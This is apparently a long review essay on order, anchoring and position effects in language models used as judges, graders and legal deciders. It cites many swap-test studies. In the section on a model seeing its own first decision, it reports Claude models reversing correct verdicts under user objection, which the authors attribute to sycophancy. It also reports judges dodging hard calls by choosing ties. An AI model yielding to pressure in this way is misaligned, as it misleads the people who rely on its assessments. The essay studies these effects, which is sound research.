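Giving an interim rating moved people's final ratings further towards whichever half came last, but it raised GPT-4o's in both orders, by 0.70 when the exonerating half came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating half did. Bessis and colleagues call this a measurement bias and treat it as a different kind of effect. GPT-4o differed from people in the general rise of about one point, but the gap between its ratings in the two orders also widened, as it did for people. The study's combined analysis found no reliable difference in this widening between people and the two models.

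Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own halfway rating. Anchoring could explain the rise when the incriminating half came first, because the halfway rating would have been high, but not the larger rise in the other order, where a low halfway rating should have pulled the final rating down. They propose asking a halfway question unrelated to guilt, which would test whether answering twice is enough to produce the effect.

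They also repeated the experiment at a lower temperature, 0.2. The average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's order effect persists at low temperature. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.2 because its ratings differed much more between cases than between orders, so the correlation could stay near 0.99 even if the order effect disappeared.

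### Three changed prompts

Bessis and colleagues then tested whether general instructions would reduce the order effect. One version told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, one told it to take its time and reason thoroughly, and one told it to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case.

The "thorough" prompt reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth. The "justify" prompt increased GPT-5.2's order effect by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it. For each model, the other two prompts made no reliable difference to the order effect. The "expert" and "justify" prompts made GPT-5.2's final ratings rise more after an interim rating. An order effect remained in both models under every prompt.

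These prompts had little chance to work, because the models had to answer with only a number. Bessis and colleagues ruled out written reasoning on purpose, since it could itself contain an interim judgement. Their results are a good reason to distrust a prompt line that asks for care or expertise, but they don't show how order would affect a model that wrote out an analysis first.

### Appeals that had divided real judges

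The models that Suttle and Lillis tested wrote out their reasoning. For each decision, a model received the facts of one of fifteen appeals, the legal question and an argument of up to 300 words for each side. Other models had written the arguments. The judging model was told to think step by step and end by naming the party that should win. The study used 20 configurations as judges, most of which were the same models with different amounts of reasoning allowed.

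For the reversal test, the researchers reused trials in which GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, had argued against GPT-4o, the least persuasive. Reversing the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. All fifteen appeals had divided the real judges, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in routine cases. But evenly matched advocates might have produced more changes.

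More reasoning did not generally make the judges more consistent. In seven of ten pairs of similar configurations, the one with more reasoning changed its verdict more often, though usually by only a few percentage points. The main exception was OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, whose rate of changed verdicts fell from 58% with minimal reasoning to 31% with medium reasoning.

Some of these changes would have happened without any reversal. To estimate how many, Suttle and Lillis measured how often each judge gave its most common answer when it saw the facts but no arguments. They conclude that reversal caused substantially more variation in almost all cases. The table converts their measure into a rate of disagreement between two runs. Each rate is given as a range because it depends on whether the judge's uncertainty is spread across all the appeals or concentrated in a few.

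| Judge | Winner changed after reversal | Expected disagreement between two runs without arguments | Wins for the party presented first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (more thinking) | 11% | 8–15% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 17% | 7–13% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more thinking) | 18% | 3–6% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 12–21% | 35% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 29–41% | 41% |
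| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 28–40% | 51% |

Chance alone could account for every change with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only about a third of the changes with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even in the same units, the comparison runs do not provide a true repeat baseline, because the judges saw no arguments in them. Two opposing arguments could make a model less certain than the facts alone would, or a strong argument could make it more certain.

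Suttle and Lillis report a positional preference in eight configurations, but their published results support only seven. The eighth was Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available for the reversal test, and its replacement showed no preference. Five of the seven favoured the party presented second and two favoured the party presented first. The reversal also changed which party was named last in the closing question, so some of the seven may have favoured the party named last there.

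Their test probably misses some preferences, because it counts every judgement rather than only the verdicts that flipped. The published percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with more thinking, flipped in 21 of 116 reversals, and that 18 of those flips favoured the second party. Twenty-one tosses of a fair coin would split this unevenly less than 0.2% of the time, yet this judge is not among the seven. A count of flips alone shows a preference in about a dozen of the 20 configurations, mostly for the second party.

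For most judges, the quality of an argument still mattered more than its position. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of trials, while neither position won more than 65% of trials for any judge.

### Order effects outside legal cases

Models have also rated people from short lists of traits, a task based on a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people gave more weight to the traits they read first. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) described job candidates with three good and three bad traits and asked models to rate each candidate from 1 to 5. Reversing the list made no difference to 77.5% of the ratings by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67.5% of those by GPT-4o. When the ratings differed, they were usually higher if the good traits came last, a recency effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave that order the higher rating in 59% of pairs and the reverse order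 the higher rating in 1.5%.

GPT-4o showed recency when it rated one candidate at a time. But when it was given both versions of a candidate side by side and had to pick one, it chose the version with the good traits first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Claude picked neither version, on the grounds that the two lists were identical.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) had ten models choose between a right and a wrong answer using documents that supported one or the other. When the models received all five documents in full at the start, which document came first made no detectable difference for nine of them. When the models had to search for evidence themselves, swapping two results on the first page changed how often nine of them adopted an answer, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points.

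A model that searches may open the first result and stop, so the order can change which evidence it sees as well as how it weighs that evidence. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because some models kept the wrong answer even after opening a document that supported the right one. The two conditions also differed in how much evidence was available, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. It does suggest that a model given a complete file may be less sensitive to order than one that chooses which documents to open.

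### When a model sees its own first decision

Suttle and Lillis also tested whether a model's first decision would act as an anchor. They had each judge decide an appeal without any arguments, then gave it GPT-5.1's argument for the losing side. In one version, the argument came in a fresh prompt that did not mention the first decision. In the other, the conversation included the judge's first decision, followed by a user message with the argument.

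An anchor should make the model less likely to change its decision in the second version. This happened with the GPT models and the larger open models. For instance, GPT-5.1 with low reasoning changed its decision in 19% of trials when it could not see its original decision and in 6% when it could. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, the figures were 74% and 46%.

All four Claude configurations, by contrast, changed their decision more often when they could see it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with more thinking, changed its decision in 11% of trials when it could not see it and in 55% when it could. For Claude Haiku 4.5, without thinking, the figures were 29% and 88%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. That is plausible, because when the decision is visible, the argument looks like a user's objection to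 what the model has just said. But the design can't separate the effect of seeing the decision from the effect of someone disputing it.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) hid a model's first answer while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice attributed to another model. In half of the conditions, "xx" replaced its first answer. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice agreed with it or gave no recommendation, Gemma never changed it. The condition with a hidden answer and no recommendation served as a baseline for chance variation.

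Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule prescribes. A visible first answer can therefore make a model less likely to revise that answer, while disagreement makes the model revise it too readily. Claude's results in the legal test could mean that the second tendency outweighed the first.

*DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models keep their first answer after a later fact makes it wrong. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of these conversations on one type of problem and 5% on another, while the smaller GPT-5-mini almost never did on either. A single score for how strongly a model anchors on its own answers would hide this difference between tasks.

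### Numbers in the prompt

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) reports an early and widely cited experiment on anchoring. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered 62 questions, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on Sunday afternoon, each with a low or a high number as a hint. The answers nearly always moved toward the hint. Asking the models to reason step by step or to ignore the hint was not enough to prevent this.

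But many of the hints were informative, such as the previous week's low or high for a question about a share price. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows how much this matters with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The anchor typically had no effect on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, the model more or less repeated the anchor, which is arguably sensible when the prompt contains no other information. People fall between these extremes, since they know something about the answer and are still influenced by the anchor.

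Sentencing is also between the extremes, because the law and the facts narrow the range without fixing a figure. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapted the German dice experiment for Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities instead of text. The prompt gave the sum of two dice before a shoplifting case. The average sentence was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9. This difference of 0.30 months is reliable but far smaller than the 2.53-month difference among the junior lawyers.

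The comparison favours the model, though, because Jev only read that someone had thrown dice, while the lawyers had to treat the number as a prosecutor's demand. Jev's sentence was also an average of the options from three to nine months, weighted by the probability it gave each. Those probabilities were widely spread, which kept the average near the middle. A closer replication would present the number as a demand and ask the model to assess it before sentencing.

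Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, reports anchoring effects that were mostly positive but varied greatly in size across six open models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research finding that a model's resistance to an anchor depends more on its confidence than on its accuracy. A confident model can resist an anchor even when it is wrong, while an unsure one may follow the anchor even when its own answer would have been right. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning reduced anchoring more than other remedies did, but none eliminated it.

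In a review process, the most likely anchor is an earlier reviewer's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts said that the text was a revision and gave its earlier score, a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when the prompt included this information. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for two of the Llama models. Ratings of code reviews barely changed.

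This may not be anchoring in the usual sense, since the models may have been responding partly to the news that the text had already failed once. In a closer test with one text, GPT-4.1 lowered its rating by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, although anchoring should have lowered it much more for 1.0. With another text, the earlier number did make some difference. The study used no earlier scores above the pass mark, so it can't show whether a high score would raise ratings.

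Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages that people had already checked for compliance with a company's rules. When an earlier model had mislabelled a message, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label in 21.6% of cases if it could not see the earlier label and in 11.3% if it could. It also changed about 10% of its own correct judgements when the researchers showed it a wrong label. Warning it to ignore the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy in this second test. The same kind of warning did not work in a test with numerical scores, where step-by-step reasoning made the shift in scores larger.

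### The outcomes of past cases

An earlier decision in a different case can be a legitimate reason for a verdict. In *Judge AI* (2026), models deciding an appeal gave far more weight to precedent than to whether the defendant was sympathetic. Overall, they decided more like students than professional judges. Following precedent is a fault only when the past decision is wrong or has no authority over the new case.

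In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed models to decide refund, warranty and similar claims by applying written criteria to the facts. Each of 65 borderline claims came with three similar past cases, and the researchers varied the recorded outcomes of those cases separately from the facts.

In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. When shown no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the claim in three of six runs. It never approved the claim when shown three weaker past claims marked as denied, but always did when the same three were marked as approved. Across all 65 claims, changing the recorded outcomes from denied to approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points.

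The effect was 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers detected no pull towards the recorded outcomes in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. But effects on individual claims can cancel out and leave an average near zero. In one set of trials, marking the past cases as approved made Opus more likely to approve 11 claims and less likely to approve 20 others.

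The facts of the past cases affected all six Claude and GPT models, including those that ignored the outcomes. With the outcomes removed, approval rates were 13 to 41 points lower when the past claims were strong than when they were weak. DeepSeek, for example, always approved the hot-water claim when it appeared with weak claims and never when it appeared with strong ones, such as a flat with no running water at all. This resembles the contrast effect that researchers have looked for in asylum judges. Yao and colleagues offer another explanation, that the model uses the strong cases to infer what the new claim lacks, but their results don't distinguish between the two.

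Instructions helped only partly. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly cut the effect of outcomes from 39 points to 22, and telling it not to rely on them cut the effect to 29. Past cases can still do harm when their outcomes are removed. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with human reviewers on 95% of claims when it saw no past cases, and less often whenever it saw past cases without their outcomes.

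## Swap tests on models that compare two answers

Researchers have run far more swap tests on models that pick the better of two answers than on models that decide legal cases. Developers rely on these comparisons to rank models, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) note in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that developers also use the verdicts to train models. The tests are also easy to run because they need no reference answers.

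*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024) found that, with ChatGPT as the judge, changing only the order of the answers could make the open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. Later tests of many more judges found order effects ranging from almost none to a changed verdict on most pairs.

### How often verdicts flip

Shi and colleagues collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The answers came from about 40 models and covered 22 tasks. The same judge could favour the answer shown first on one task and the answer shown second on another. Judges with similar overall consistency often disagreed about particular pairs of answers, and the pairs they disagreed on were more prone to order effects.

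Lech Mazur (2026) showed judges two lightly edited versions of the same story, then swapped their order. Among pairs for which a judge made a definite choice both times, the median judge changed its choice on 45%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so on 66%. On average, judges picked the story shown first 63% of the time. Mazur built the test after noticing the problem in everyday use of GPT-5.4, so that model's poor result was partly to be expected.

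Random mistakes alone are a poor explanation for a flip rate of 66%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows that a judge that prefers one answer but sometimes picks the other by mistake flips on at most half of all pairs, if the mistakes are independent and equally likely in both orders. A higher rate suggests that the judge favors one position. For example, a judge that picked the first story 78% of the time, regardless of content, would flip on about 66% of pairs.

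*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to real review work. Each of its 1,858 pairs contains an experiment design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with a planted flaw, such as a metric that does not match the claim being tested. The designs are typically about 1,050 words long and differ in only 2% of the text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in about 66% of single judgements, but chose it in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When swapping the order flips the model's choice, one verdict is right and the other wrong, so the flip rate works out to about 46%. The newer Claude Opus 5 chose the sound design in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, and its flip rate was roughly 16% to 20%.

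These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary set of proposals, because the researchers had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders. That left a larger share of pairs on which judges are likely to flip.

At the low end, *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5% when Jev, the model from the sentencing experiment with dice, compared statements in two political science studies. Jev favoured the second statement in one study and showed almost no order preference in the other.

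### Separating order from chance

Zarei and colleagues tested both kinds of variation on the same material. They had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, after making the summaries nearly equal in length. When the judges had to pick a winner, flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. The researchers then ran identical prompts three times for 50 of the articles, with the summaries first.

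| Judge | Flip rate in the three runs | Verdicts that changed between identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45–47% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42–46% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31–33% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 21–26% | 14.9% |

Chance explains almost none of GPT-4o-mini's flips but could explain more than half of those by GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When the summaries came before the article, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary was first on 11% of all pairs and whichever was second on 12%, as one would expect from chance. When the article came first, the split was 19% to 6%, so position did affect its choices in that layout.

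Other repeat tests also suggest that flips come mainly from order rather than chance. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) gave four small open models 100 pairs twice in the same order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts per judge. Jev picked the same winner in 98.6% of identical repeats, so chance accounts for only a small part of its flips too.

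A single flip on a close pair could easily be chance, even if the judge rarely changes its verdict when a comparison is repeated in the same order. Ayyagari found that chance variation was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts about 5% of the time overall, but about 40% of the time on comparisons where its verdict varied at all.

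Ayyagari also swapped the order of answers from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model on 80 questions. The same model won overall in both orders, and repeated runs were about equally stable in each. Ayyagari concluded that position bias was ruled out for that pair of models, but the evidence is too weak to support this because neither result shows how many individual verdicts changed when the answers were swapped.

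### Why the results differ so much

One likely reason is that the two answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one model's answers were clearly better. But part of that relationship follows from how they measure the quality gap. They calculate it from the judge's own verdicts and count each flipped pair as half a win for each side. A judge that flips on every pair therefore produces a gap of zero, and one that flips on 40% of pairs can produce a gap of at most 0.3 out of a possible 0.5.

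Shaik and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the same judges two sets of pairs. Flip rates were 32% to 50% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, and 17% to 38% on the more conversational MT-Bench. Each judge flipped less often on MT-Bench. The two sets differ in more than how close the paired answers are, but the comparison shows that flip rates depend partly on the material.

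Similar wording is a poor guide to which pairs will flip. Zarei and colleagues found that the summaries in flipped pairs were only negligibly more similar than those in consistent pairs. But nearly all their summaries were close paraphrases, so this result may not hold for pairs that differ more.

The quality of the options can reverse which position a model prefers. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing two résumés favoured the first candidate when both were strong and the second when both were weak. The prompt layout can also reverse the preference. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the summaries came before the article, those figures were 7% and 26%.

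Larger models and models that reason before answering are often more consistent, but there are many exceptions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that turning on a model's thinking mode raised its consistency from 83–91% to 91–94%. Those ranges cover several kinds of bias, so they do not isolate order effects. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges and concluded that small, cheap models had the strongest positional preferences, although its results show GPT-5.4-mini was less biased than the full GPT-5.4. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would all score below 0.05 on their measure, but only one did.

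That measure is the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that with Qwen the first slot won about 69% or 31% of the time. These numbers look much smaller than the flip rates in other studies, partly because flips towards opposite slots cancel out in this measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.004, yet flipped on about 46% of the pairs of experiment designs. The material also differed, so the difference in measures explains only part of this gap.

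Even the ranking of judges changes from one test to another. DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-strongest positional preference of the 21 judges, but Mazur names it one of the two cleanest judges in the story test. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in Yagubyan's experiment, but the second summary in both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts. A low flip rate on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be consistent on other material.

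### When the judge can call a tie

If two answers are equally good, a judge that must pick one has no sound basis for choosing, so even a slight bias towards one slot can decide the result. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices cannot reveal how often this happens. For example, if judges choose answer A 60% of the time, they may nearly always have a real preference, or they may find the answers equal in most cases and lean towards A in the rest.

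Swap tests show why a single order cannot separate a judge's preference from the effect of position. Suppose the odds that a judge picks answer A are 4 to 1 when A comes first and 1 to 1 when it comes second. If position has an equally strong effect in both orders, the judge's underlying preference is 2 to 1 for A, and coming first doubles an answer's odds. Someone who saw only the first order might attribute the full 4 to 1 odds to quality.

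Letting judges call a tie often fails, on its own, to make their verdicts consistent across the two orders. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, full reversals became less common in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. But judges often picked a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. If those pairs count as disagreements, inconsistency rose in six of the eight combinations. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, for example, full reversals fell from 27% to 13%, but total disagreement rose from 27% to 39%.

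The option to answer "Equal" can also change the verdicts of a judge that rarely uses it. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose it, yet with the option available, its flip rate rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first. The judge and the question format may both matter. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a DeepSeek judge called a tie in 95.8% of comparisons between an answer and an exact copy of it, but still leaned slightly towards the second slot when the answers differed.

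The "Equal" option helped more when the judge first wrote a separate analysis of each summary. Zarei and colleagues then had the judge compare the summaries on four criteria, such as how much important information they contained. Together, the analyses and the "Equal" option cut total disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without either. The judge analysed each summary alone, so both orders of the comparison could use the same analyses.

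Much of this consistency came from ties. With both changes in place, judges called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner in only 9% to 29%. The study had no human ratings to check whether the summaries were equally good. Similarly, in Mazur's results, the judge with the lowest flip rate, 20%, gave definite verdicts on only 55% of the material. A judge can reduce its flip rate by avoiding hard decisions, so a useful report also has to state how often the judge gives a definite verdict.

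### Flips as a sign of unreliable judgement

Shaik and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with JudgeBench's reference answers. In the original order, the verdicts matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs that did not flip and on 47% to 51% of those that did.

Accuracy on flipped pairs is always 50% across both orders, so the result for consistent pairs is more informative. Verdicts on consistent pairs were wrong about a third of the time. That is better than chance, so consistency is some evidence of correctness, but it is a poor substitute for checking the answer.

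The researchers also tried to predict flips from a judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one pair that would flip and one that would not, their predictor ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62% to 85% of the time. It did better than a predictor that combined several other clues, including the judge's stated confidence. This could help reviewers find doubtful verdicts without running every comparison twice, but only for models whose internal activity they can inspect.

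A model can explain a verdict well and still show an order effect. Ebadian and colleagues examined pairs on which a model chose the sound design in only one order, usually when that design came first. They had another model check whether the explanation for the correct verdict identified the flaw planted in the other design. Claude Opus 4.6's explanations did so in 92% of cases. Its correct verdicts were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, but it still preferred the flawed design when the order changed.

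In one of their examples, a flawed design excluded certain failures from its win-rate calculation. The judge wrote that this exclusion "raises a red flag" when the sound design came first, but praised it as a perfect solution when the flawed design came first. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no obvious reason to suspect that the verdict depended on order.

### The order of a scoring rubric

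Scoring one answer at a time removes the first and second slots, but not every order effect. Many prompts list the possible scores with a description of each, and Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of this list matters. Six open models scored the same texts on a five-point scale while the researchers rotated and reversed the list, so each score appeared equally often in every position. A model unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time.

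When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the score listed first 12% of the time. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time. When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

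Changing the order of the rubric changed the top-scoring answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging scores over several orders reduces the effect, but it improved agreement with human ratings mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. A model that grades applications against a list of outcomes could have the same problem, even if it grades them one at a time.

### From comparing answers to deciding a case

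Choosing between two answers is a different task from weighing evidence on one question. Praise for one story need not count against the other. In a burglary trial, though, the stolen watch and the phone across town both bear on whether the defendant did it, so a judge has to combine them. A preference for the first of two stories therefore does not imply that the first evidence in a trial will get the most weight.

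Criminal courts also have a rule for ties. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the court must acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case. A comparison of two equally good summaries has no such default outcome. Researchers could test whether stating the acquittal rule makes models more consistent by comparing verdicts on balanced cases with and without it.

A flipped verdict also matters more in a single case than in a ranking of models. In Ayyagari's repeated runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed individual verdicts, but its top three and top five models stayed the same because the variation largely averaged out over hundreds of questions. Alternating the order of answers can also cancel out a judge's preference for one position when results are averaged. But a defendant gets only one verdict, so an error in someone else's favour does not make up for a wrong conviction.

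The findings apply most directly to reviews that compare two options, such as two bids, two research proposals or two versions of a contract clause. In these reviews, as in the test with planted flaws, a small difference in wording can determine which option is sound, and the reviewer may see the options in only one order.

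## Long files and long sessions: position and earlier verdicts

A swap test needs only two orders, because the judge compares only two answers. A model that reviews real work may get a file of several hundred pages, or fifty applications in one conversation. In a long file, the model may miss a decisive passage because of its position. In a long session, its verdicts on earlier items may influence its verdict on the next.

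### Finding a passage in a long text

*Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues (2024), made the effect of position widely known. The researchers gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's place in the set. Models answered best when it came first or last. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's performance fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle.

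Li and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in four languages. Each question came with 20 documents, with the right one in one of five positions. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points. None of these models reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
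| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models were still slightly worse in the middle. Turning on thinking mode made the accuracy of two DeepSeek models more even across positions.

A gap of two points is about what chance would produce. Suppose position has no overall effect on accuracy, but moving the document changes whether the answer is right on one question in ten. With 500 questions per language, the best and worst of five positions would still typically differ by about two points. Position may therefore have no overall effect on GPT-5.2's accuracy in this test, although moving the document could change some individual answers.

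The problem was once serious when models had to find a stated fact among 20 documents, but it is now hard to measure in the best models. GPT-5.2 is older than the GPT-6 models that Yao and colleagues tested on refund claims, so current models may do even better. But the improvement doesn't extend to every task or language. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied with the position of the right option by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese.

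Position may also matter less in practice than in such tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that position had only a marginal effect when a search system supplied the documents. Such a system also returns misleading passages, and a bad position reduces their influence as well as that of the right passage.

### When the surrounding text looks similar

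Models have more trouble when the text around the important passage resembles it. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school mathematics problems, each placed in the middle or at the end of a long text. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end of a 64,000-token text. It solved only 8% in the middle when the rest of the text was other problems with worked solutions, but did as well in the middle as at the end when the rest was encyclopaedia and news prose.

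Four newer models did better when the surrounding problems had worked solutions. At the same length, three of them were within six points as accurate on a problem in the middle as on one at the end, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, fell from 100% to 68% in a text of only 8,000 tokens.

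These losses may come less from position than from confusion about which problem to solve. Among dozens of unanswered problems, the last one is the natural one to solve. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Zhang and colleagues accept that confusion between similar questions could explain part of their result. They also used only 50 problems per condition, so the smaller differences are uncertain. In a case file, a model could similarly take a date from one invoice and apply it to another.

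Current long-context tests offer little help with the harder question of how models weigh what they find. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the 11 benchmarks they examined controlled the position of a reasoning task, the surrounding text and the length together. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes three newer tests. In MRCR v2, a model must reproduce one particular reply from a conversation with several identical requests. In GraphWalks, it must trace connections through a list, and in Oolong, it must combine information from many labelled items.

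A model could score perfectly on all three and still give too much weight to the last argument it reads. In the burglary file, it might quote the passages about the watch and the phone correctly wherever they appear, yet convict in one order and acquit in the other. To test for this in a long file, a researcher would first confirm that the model can find the decisive passages at every position, then move them and see whether the verdict changes.

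These results also don't justify shortening a file by cutting out its middle. As *Distractor-Aware Truncation* points out, a model still uses the middle, though less well, and cutting it removes the answer altogether if the answer is there.

### Checking claims against evidence

Fact-checking is closer to adjudication than question answering is. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had five open models label claims as supported or refuted. They put each claim's evidence in a single block and placed it at 11 positions in texts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The rest of each text came from the Wikipedia article on llamas.

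The table gives accuracy on one of the three sets of claims. The evidence supports half of the claims in that set. The ranges show each model's worst and best results across the four text lengths.

| Model | No evidence | Evidence alone | Evidence first | Evidence in the middle | Evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 76% | 56–70% | 46–53% | 55–67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% | 67–76% |
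| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% | 79–82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% | 70–81% |

When the evidence was in the middle, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was near chance, and lower than with no evidence. The irrelevant text hid the evidence and also made the model worse at using knowledge from its training. Llama-3.1-70B was much steadier, though its accuracy fell to 64% when the evidence came about 70% of the way through an 8,000-token text.

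Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came first or last, but Qwen3-32B had its lowest result in the table when the evidence came at the very end. Putting important evidence last would therefore have helped some models and harmed others. Accuracy also generally fell as texts got longer, although both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

The experiment moved the evidence as a single block, so it measured how well each model used the evidence as a whole when irrelevant material surrounded it. It doesn't show whether the first or last of several conflicting items has more influence. The models are also small or old by current standards, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what a leading model would do.

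Training can reduce the effect. *LONGCRAFTER* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, could reliably identify evidence at different positions after training on 2,000 examples in which each step of the answer quoted the passage it relied on.

If a model is weak at using facts in the middle of a long text, this would matter most to people without a lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite a survey of American chief judges and court clerks, who said that such people often bury important facts in long narratives. A lawyer would normally move those facts to the front. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks miss this problem because lawyers have already organized the benchmark questions.

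They base the link to model errors partly on Liu's findings, but models have improved since then, which weakens that part of the argument. A good current model will probably find one important date in a rambling statement. It may have more trouble when the statement describes ten similar arguments with a landlord and only one of them matters.

### Security flaws in code

In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025), Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli tested six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on more than 750 files with known security flaws. The flaws were of three common kinds, including code that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. In a further experiment, they moved the same faulty lines to different places in files of different sizes.

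The models tended to miss flaws near the end of large files. Sovrano and colleagues call this "lost in the end" because the models had no comparable difficulty with the middle. The result may differ from claim checking because a claim contains names and events that the model can match with the evidence, while a request to find any unsafe line gives it much less to match. Human reviewers on GitHub similarly commented less on files further down the list.

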